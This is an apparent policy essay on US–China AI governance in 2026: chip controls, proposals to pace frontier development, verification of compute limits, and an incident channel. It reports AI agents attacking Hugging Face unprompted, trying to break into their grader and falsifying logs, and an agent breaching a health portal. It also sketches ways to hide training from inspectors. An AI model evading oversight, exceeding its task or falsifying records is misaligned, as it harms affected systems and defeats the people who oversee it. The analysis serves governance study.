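In early September, Xiao had asked both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands that the largest AI systems use. The rule can also apply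 to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies.

Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence. The department also required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of smuggling, with an exception for some American companies. In the same document it formally cancelled Biden's last big chip rule, which nobody had ever enforced.

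The timing might reflect domestic pressure as well as a calculated message to Xi. Reuters' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* observed that Trump often threatens Beijing with technology restrictions before such meetings, but the department was also under attack at home over reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang, the most prominent corporate opponent of the controls, had resigned as head of Nvidia earlier that month. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the Chinese scholar Chen Hong said the rule looked hasty and reflected domestic pressure and struggles between departments. The same article cited a report that Bessent had pushed the rule through. He had also brought AI into his talks with China before the September summit, so Beijing could not easily dismiss the rule as the work of people outside the dialogue.

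Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Xi nevertheless gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport, and the Chinese account of their meeting promised more cooperation on AI. NDTV explained that Xi had other reasons to be friendly, including a trade truce that would expire in January and a wish to strengthen Trump's position against officials who wanted even more controls. The two leaders still discussed AI despite the rule, but neither government announced any Chinese safety measure in response to it.

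## The 2026 call for a joint slowdown and whether it could be verified

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief among developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary, though no company could risk slowing down alone. Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models, without being told to.

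Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, borrowed the petition's name for his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. He also worried about the Hugging Face attack, in which agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment, or making a system's aims match its developers' intentions, could greatly reduce the danger.

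Amodei wanted each leading company to let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States would seek an arrangement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for that arrangement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The second most ambitious is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

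OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea and promised to admit evaluators too. He told Fortune that Trump and Xi should win the Nobel Peace Prize if they reached a deal. "I don't think this is hard," he said, according to Hindustan Times. "This is like a one-page document." The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reported that OpenAI had already paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown, saying that companies already had strong incentives to make their systems safe.

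Altman was right that the promise could fit on a page, since the pledges of 2015 and 2024 were shorter. Agreements with inspections are much longer because negotiators have to settle who may inspect what.

### How the two governments answered

On 14 September, Trump rejected the call for a joint slowdown. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported Trump's view that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He had also called the fear of AI a hoax. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

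David Sacks gave a different reason. He said that China had rejected a slowdown, and that the United States could neither trust it nor verify what it did. But Trump wanted to stay ahead, so better inspections in China would not have changed his answer, though they could have changed the answer of a president who wanted a deal and feared being cheated. Inspections also make no difference in the version of the earlier game where a player does best by racing alone. After the summit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on regulating AI because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to Babel's *Трамп заявив, що не хоче співпрацювати з Китаєм у регулюванні ШІ*, a Ukrainian report of a Reuters story.

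Sacks overstated China's refusal. On the day Trump rejected the slowdown, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, denounced "fear-mongering" in the American debate. But he was answering company executives, and Washington had not offered China a slowdown. Other Chinese officials and advisers sounded more interested. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, told state media that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement, which is close to what Amodei wanted. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation. Babel adds that Trump claimed Xi had agreed to leave things as they were, while Xi had apparently favoured more active regulation.

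Beijing might still have refused a limit on its own laboratories. Nobody with the authority to make the offer had tested whether it would accept.

### Whose advantage a slowdown would serve

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal a ploy to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of the governance of AI, in a passage quoted at length in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, wrote that certain countries used talk of national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, presents this as a comment on Amodei's proposal. But Chen's article appeared in an official journal only a day after Amodei's essay, so he had probably written it earlier, and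 it is better evidence of what he already believed than of his response to the proposal.

Amodei's own terms gave the Chinese critics grounds to object. He promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". Because he also wanted tight chip controls and an end to distillation, China would have had to slow down while behind, as its rival made it harder to catch up. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci doubted that China would negotiate with people who called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger".

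The New Indian Express analyses the essay using a model of a two-country race by KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. Amodei plans for this case and wants export controls to prevent it. But in the model, the sprint ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't make it more afraid. If the model is right, information about accidents might do more to slow China than another chip rule. However, the model leaves out a practical benefit of the controls, which is that a country can't sprint very fast without chips.

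Amodei has since given some evidence that his call was not a ploy and that he intended to slow down himself. Anthropic let evaluators in, and it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was credible to those competitors because Anthropic gave up ground to them. Beijing could infer much less from it, because Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at up to six to twelve months, and because Anthropic meant to use some of the time to protect its new model from theft. One company's decision also cannot commit the American government.

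### What a limit would measure

By the end of November, the companies were arguing about what to limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for American legislation that would include a speed limit. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to help build the next one, to give people time to study it. Anthropic had already imposed a 14-day wait on its own models, with an exception for safety work.

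On the same day, 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about eight, and better models score lower.

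Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. That can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

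Measuring perplexity requires access to the model, which is a further drawback between rival states. Americans can download and test many Chinese models, but Chinese officials cannot do the same with most of the leading American ones, and neither side can test a model it doesn't know exists. A waiting period is no easier to check from abroad. Amodei compares his speed limit to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the superpowers capped their missiles. Satellites could count those missiles, but The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes.

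The newspaper prefers the example of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. AI negotiators could likewise start with the most visible parts of AI development, which are the chips and the buildings that house them.

### A draft agreement with numbers in it

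The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. Four MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty on this basis, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. A halt goes much further than Amodei's pacing, but it is easier to police in one respect. Any large training run would violate a halt, whereas under a limit on pace an inspector would still have to work out whether the run was too fast.

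The draft measures training by the number of operations, or individual calculations, that chips perform. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. It also bans groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

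A calculation shows what an inspector would have to find. A chip that performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for an H100, performs about 3.5×10^21 in 100 days. For a run of 10^26 operations, a developer would therefore need

10^26 / (4×10^14 × 8.64×10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

for 100 days. For a run of 10^24, the number is about 290. With cooling and networking, each chip draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts. The larger run therefore uses about 40 megawatts, as much as a small city's homes, and needs an industrial building with its own substation. The smaller one uses 0.4 megawatts and would fit on one floor of an office block.

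A low limit is safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues chose a low one because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Some well-known models of 2025 were already above it, including the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 operations. The 16-chip rule is meant to make up for the fact that small sites are hard to detect. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, which is too slow to be useful. But a cheater could link eighteen such groups and do it in 100 days if the connections between them were fast enough.

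### What inspectors could observe

Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors with access to their records could establish how many new chips exist and who bought them. Chips that buyers already own are harder to account for. Even half of the smuggled chips that Epoch AI estimates are in China would be enough for eleven simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations. That estimate is too rough for a government to rule out one secret run by subtracting the known chips from it. Scher and colleagues want to find the existing stock through supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence and surprise inspections. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each country would assume the other was hiding chips.

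TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind* reports that in 2025 Sacks, playing down the danger of smuggling, said AI server racks were eight feet tall and weighed two tons, and that it was "very easy to basically verify" where they were. He was talking about American chips exported to known customers, not about what anyone did with them, so he did not contradict himself in 2026. But if racks are easy to find, at least part of an agreement can be verified.

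Satellites can photograph a large data centre while workers are still laying its foundations, and its cooling equipment and power lines indicate roughly how much capacity it has. This doesn't require the other side's permission, but it works much better for a 40-megawatt site than for a 0.4-megawatt one. A government could also hide a forbidden training run inside a known data centre, where the building and its power use would look normal.

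Inspectors would need each owner to report what its chips were doing. These reports would reduce what inspectors had to check, but not eliminate it. Suppose a company declares a site with 100,000 chips, which could perform about 3.5×10^26 operations in 100 days. If the company reports an approved training run of 1×10^26 operations and says it used the rest to answer customers' questions, inspectors still have to check that the other 2.5×10^26 operations weren't used for undeclared training.

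Inspectors inside the building can count chips, see how they are connected and look for signs of training. Training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a chip answering users' questions needs to communicate with only a few others. The owner could also save copies of the model at intervals during a declared training run. Inspectors would then choose an interval at random, rerun the training from the copy at its start and check whether the result matched the copy at its end. If it did, the run was probably what the owner had declared, but this check would not detect an undeclared run elsewhere. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first.

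A chip could keep a tamper-proof record of its work and send a summary to inspectors, which would reduce the need for visits. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop such mechanisms, but they describe remote checking as at an early stage and think owners could probably get around it if inspectors didn't know where the chips were. If the reporting required an update, an owner could decline to install it. China would also have to trust that an American-designed chip reported only what the treaty required, and the United States would have to trust the same of Huawei's chips.

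Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the most advanced AI research. They want governments to interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers. Intelligence services would also recruit informants among them. Insiders can reveal what satellites can't, as the Biopreparat defector did, but governments can't count on someone defecting when they need the information. The evaluators inside Anthropic can report on that company, but no such evaluators work for foreigners inside Chinese laboratories, and the Chinese government has no particular reason to believe American evaluators.

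These methods are more likely to expose a secret project together than any one of them is alone. If, for illustration, chip records, satellites and insiders each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a project in any year, together they would have about a 66 per cent chance. That is well above the 1/3 that was enough to keep a fully trusting government honest when racing alone was worth 5.

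But the inspectors have to find the project in time. If a cheat diverts existing chips, the whole run takes 100 days, and the same methods have only about a 25 per cent chance of exposing it before it ends. If the cheat must first spend a year building a secret data centre, the chance rises to about 74 per cent. An agreement would therefore be better at stopping secret construction than the secret use of existing chips. It helps if those chips are already in a few known places when inspections begin, which is why the draft requires countries to consolidate them.

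### How better algorithms erode a limit

A limit on operations gets weaker every year because developers learn to achieve the same results with less computing. Scher and colleagues used a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 study also by Ho and colleagues, put the factor at about six. Because the reductions compound, the difference is large after a few years. The table shows how many H100 chips a developer would need, over 100 days, to match what 10^26 operations can achieve at the start.

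| Years later | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 130 |
| 4 | 360 | 22 |

At the sixfold rate, a project that once needed its own substation would need only 22 chips after four years, slightly more than the draft allows outside monitored sites. After a little over two and a half years, a model trained within the strict limit of 10^24 could match today's 10^26 models. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

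Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, which equals roughly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another such discovery, or a way of building AI that uses far less computing, could make a treaty obsolete with little warning.

Judging by Kaplan's figures, a limit of 10^26 training operations would already be too high. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. He also wrote that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing Anthropic uses. If analysts can't accurately estimate the computing used to train models that an American company sells openly, they will struggle to do so for a secret Chinese model.

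This is why the MIRI draft also bans research. It would prohibit work on better general-purpose training methods, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Even without a ban, an agreement might slow this research, because researchers need many chips to test new ideas, so the table may exaggerate the erosion. But AI systems now do some of the research themselves. The research ban seems to be the promise in the draft least likely to be verifiable, because a new algorithm can begin with one person and a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues compare the ban to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, but those fields have fewer legitimate commercial uses.

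### What inspections could give away

Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. The transparency–security trade-off is severe here because some secrets in a data centre are small enough to carry out of the building. An inspector who can read a trained model to check it may also be able to copy it, which would give a rival the product of the whole training run.

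The training code is nearly as valuable. Inspectors have to see a company's training methods to confirm that it used only approved ones. If they learn a more efficient method, their government can use it to cheat on the agreement by training a forbidden model with fewer chips, which are easier to hide.

Armed forces would worry more about the list of sites. In a war, an enemy could use a complete register of a country's AI chips to target missiles and cyberattacks. The draft gives this fear some support, because it allows members to go beyond sanctions and "disrupt, slow, or impede" dangerous development in a country that breaks the rules. Chinese officials could suspect that Washington wanted the addresses for such attacks. American officials would suspect the same of Beijing, and their country has more data centres to lose. Visitors might also learn which parts of the government use each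 site.

Using equipment to check training runs could reduce what inspectors learn. Like the missile sensor of the 1980s, a device might examine a run inside a sealed room and report only whether the run broke the limit, which would remove the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman identified. To guard against hidden back doors, the two countries could each build half of the device, or they could destroy it after use so that it could not carry data out. Nobody has yet shown that such a system works at the scale of a modern data centre when the owner is trying to defeat it.

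### Which promises could be checked

Sacks is right that the United States can't verify a treaty like MIRI's, at least for now, but he is wrong if he meant that it can't verify anything about Chinese AI. Whether it can verify a promise depends on what is promised. I group the promises below using my own judgement, based on the methods just described.

| Promise | What the other country could observe | When it could check |
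|---|---|---|
| Publish safety tests of released models | The published results, and its own tests of models it can download | Now, though closed models need special access |
| Build no more very large data centres | Construction, cooling and power lines | Now, mostly by satellite |
| Keep all large groups of chips at declared sites | Sales records, chip counts and surprise visits | After years of tracing existing chips |
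| Train no model above a set number of operations | Records from chips, repeated calculations and visits | After years of work on secure equipment |
| Make new models wait before they help build others | Company records and staff | Perhaps never without foreigners inside the company |
| Do no research on better training methods | Interviews, informants and whistleblowers | Perhaps never with much confidence |

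The promises that governments could check now would do the least to slow AI. A ban on very large new data centres would leave developers free to use the ones they have, and published tests don't limit anything. Such promises might still be worth having, as the 1963 nuclear test ban was, even though the superpowers went on testing underground for decades.

Several American groups want governments to start the slower work before agreeing on any limit. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing itself that September. In October, the blogger josefely (2026), in *How could the US and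 China verifiably slow AI?*, surveyed methods a country can use alone and those that need its rival's help, and sketched how governments might combine them after a frightening accident. Each year there are more chips to trace and smaller groups of them become dangerous, so a government that waits for trust or an accident before it starts preparing may find that the checks it needs no longer work.

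The United States could also slow down a little without a promise from China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Washington could require American companies to pace their work today with essentially no further preparation. mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the country needs China's agreement if China can't overtake it. The American lead limits how long such a slowdown could last. Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company would catch up after about six months of an American pause, and Amodei's figures are similar. That is easily long enough for a six-week delay, but not for the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment. Sacks has said that Chinese models are only months behind, so he would presumably object even to the shorter delay.

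## The Trump–Xi dialogue of 2026 and the channel for AI incidents

While American companies argued about a slowdown, the American and Chinese governments were negotiating something much smaller. In September 2026 they agreed to hold AI talks, which the US government calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By early December they had published very little about either, and some of the reported terms are known only from what American officials told reporters.

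### An agreement that one side wrote down

The Trump administration had shown little interest in such talks until Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in the spring. Daniel Remler, who had taken part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair". Shortly before Trump flew to Beijing in May, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not decided what it would look like or how formal it would be.

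The two governments described the outcome of the Beijing summit differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) listed 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases and two new boards for trade and investment, but did not mention AI. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

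American officials confirmed this only in interviews. AI Safety China reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named talks on "AI protocols" as one of the summit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Trump was less enthusiastic in a Fox News interview quoted by Geopolitechs, saying that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other". The White House may have left AI out of its list because the president was not yet sure he wanted the talks.

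Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. They began in September, about eighteen weeks after the summit. Neither government seems to have explained the delay. Trade disputes may have contributed, since Bessent was handling both subjects. When he spoke to Chinese officials in late July, a source familiar with the discussions complained to Axios that China had adopted measures that put American firms at risk and had kept escalating when Washington objected (*Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026). On 7 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about rumours that AI talks were only weeks away. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said only that the two sides were in contact on the subject (邵 and 冯, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*, 2026). The next day the American agencies published their accusations about distillation.

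### Two versions of the September agreement

The talks went ahead despite that quarrel. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The ministry evidently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the session, according to the Taiwanese United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

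Diplomats had led the Chinese side in Geneva, so putting trade negotiators in charge was a change. In May, analysts at Fudan University had predicted it. They thought it practical, because the trade teams meet often and have a stable working relationship, but they also expected it to shift the AI talks towards export controls. The arrangement also means that a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks even if the two sides had no disagreement about AI. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027.

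The governments published separate accounts of the Washington summit when it ended. Both promised a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. They differed on smaller points:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| **What to call the technology** | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout, with no mention of a new term |
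| **Next exchange** | By November | In November 2026 |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) give the American wording. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording. The disagreement about the name is trivial, but it is a useful warning because the Chinese government's account differed from what the White House announced, that same weekend, that Xi had agreed to.

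Neither account defined an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody knew which events would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said the talks might cover, for example, autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel.

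Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who wants tighter chip controls, said these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still thought the dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

### What happened in November

Chinese officials said little about the next session. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Mao told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. That answer suggests that the foreign ministry was not running the talks.

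On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to passages quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. So the channel was not yet working in the second week of November, and neither government appears to have announced since then that it is.

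United Daily News reported that the next session would be on 27 November. Public reports up to 5 December do not show whether it took place. The Chinese commerce ministry announced the September session within days, so a week without an announcement is weak evidence that the November session was postponed. But the ministry made the September announcement during Xi's visit to Washington, when both governments wanted good news. Either government may have preferred to keep a more technical meeting quiet.

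The two armed forces did meet that month. Their working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). At the September summit the armed forces had also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Military officers on both sides are therefore used to meeting each other, while the officials who handle AI haven't had time to establish that routine.

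Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rule on renting chips. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more on AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control, but mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

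This was a change of tone for Trump, who had dismissed guardrails in September. He had reason to sound more careful, because a run of technology outages had put him under pressure at home and led to the White House cyber director losing his job. It is too early to say whether he has changed his policy.

### A promise about military decisions

Bessent was more specific the same day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He then rephrased this, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

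A promise not to let machines make any military decision alone is different from a promise not to launch major operations without a human. The first would ban the guns that navies have long had that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. The second would allow those guns, and would also allow a general to order an attack with a thousand drones and let them choose whom to kill, because a human had launched the operation.

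"Involved" is also a weaker term than "human control", which the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons uses. An officer who approves each AI recommendation within two seconds is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that the Chinese army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless somebody defines which decisions must stay with people.

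It's also uncertain how far Xi agreed. VOA found no mention of the understanding in the written statements released after the talks, and the Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control. The leaders could have put the understanding in writing. On the same day, they joined Vladimir Putin in declaring that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. Russia might have objected to mentioning AI in that declaration, as it had objected to similar language before, but Washington and Beijing could have published a separate statement.

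The meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. American negotiators had needed about a year to agree on one sentence for Lima. Most likely Trump said something about keeping humans in charge, Xi agreed in general terms, and Bessent, who had few other results to show from the trip, made the exchange sound firmer than it was. This reading fits the evidence, but a private note of the meeting could disprove it.

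TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. This omission matters more for weapons such as drones than it did for nuclear weapons. A government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, whatever its rival does. In a battle between drones, the side that waits for a human to decide may lose, so each army would want to know that the other was waiting too. The evidence would be in the weapons' software and their operators' orders, which neither army will show the other.

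### How a warning would travel

Suppose a Chinese company is testing AI agents, and one of them escapes and breaks into the computers of an American hospital chain. An engineer at the company notices at two in the morning. For a warning to help, the company must tell a Chinese regulator, the regulator must decide that the event is serious enough to report abroad, and someone in Beijing must contact someone in Washington who can reach the hospitals, all within hours.

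In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described what the channel would require. Each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would probably also need technical staff for this, perhaps at their existing AI safety institutes.

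The first requirement may be the hardest to meet. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, and *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Australia is an American ally, and a Chinese hospital could not expect to hear sooner unless the law or a standing arrangement required the company to report the breach.

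Experts disagree about the threshold for using the channel. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer messages, but many would arrive after the damage. Triolo's would give defenders time to act but would also produce many reports of break-ins that caused no harm. The governments could use both, with technicians exchanging early reports and ministers hearing only about the serious ones. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident that affects nuclear command or similarly critical systems should go quickly to the two leaders.

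A useful message would be short, but it would have to give the time of the break-in, the systems affected, a way to recognise the agent's traffic, whether the agent was still running and how to block it. It wouldn't need to explain how the company had trained the agent or what else the agent could do. It would still reveal that the company's agents could escape, so the sender might hold back some details at first. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

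A government may also report false information about an incident in good faith. Nearly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July, and VOA, citing Reuters, reported that they tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. A government that passed on the developer's first account of such an incident could be relying on logs the agents had falsified.

### Why a warning needs so little trust

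A limit on AI development requires each government to give something up and to rely on its rival doing the same. In the first version of the earlier game, a government could safely hold back only if it thought the chance that its rival would also hold back was above 2/3.

Acting on a warning requires much less trust. Suppose an American official receives a warning about the hospitals, and ignoring a true warning would do 50 times as much harm as searching their networks. If a search would stop the agent, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the warning is true exceeds 2 per cent. The official can think the Chinese government is lying most of the time and still be right to search. American hospitals can also check the warning on their own computers without inspecting anything in China, just as the victims of commercial hacking could examine their own networks after 2015.

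The sender doesn't need much trust either. China would warn the United States mainly for its own sake, because Americans who found a Chinese AI agent in their hospitals might take it for an attack and retaliate. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had warned in May that others could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack.

But a receiver needs more trust to believe a claim about the sender's motives than to act on information about where to look. A government that had attacked the hospitals on purpose would also call it an accident. The table below uses invented numbers to show how an American official might reason. The official at first considers an accident and an attack equally likely, and then sees what Beijing does.

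| What Beijing does | How often after an accident | How often after an attack | Chance that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a warning with a working way to stop the agent | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Denies any intent but gives no useful details | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| Stays silent | 10% | 40% | 20% |

The last column is the second divided by the sum of the second and third. In the first row, for instance, 60/(60 + 10) is about 86 per cent. The useful warning persuades because an attacker who explained how to stop the attack would ruin it. A late warning proves much less, because the attack may already have achieved its purpose. A bare denial leaves the official more suspicious than before.

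Once a channel exists, the official expects an innocent government to use it, so silence becomes more alarming. If Chinese companies told Beijing about only half of their accidents, silence would follow 55 per cent of accidents instead of 10, and the chance of an accident after silence would be 58 per cent instead of 20. An official who overestimated how much Beijing knew would mistake its ignorance for guilt, which could be dangerous. A channel might therefore make some crises worse without domestic rules requiring companies to report accidents.

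### False alarms and probing

Either government could use the channel to mislead. A false warning might make American companies shut down systems or send their best security staff to the wrong place. But if a government sent so many false warnings that only one in a hundred were true, the official with the 2 per cent threshold would do better to ignore them all, and the sender would lose a way to prevent retaliation after a real accident. False alarms are most tempting to a government that expects to need the channel only once, such as at the start of a war.

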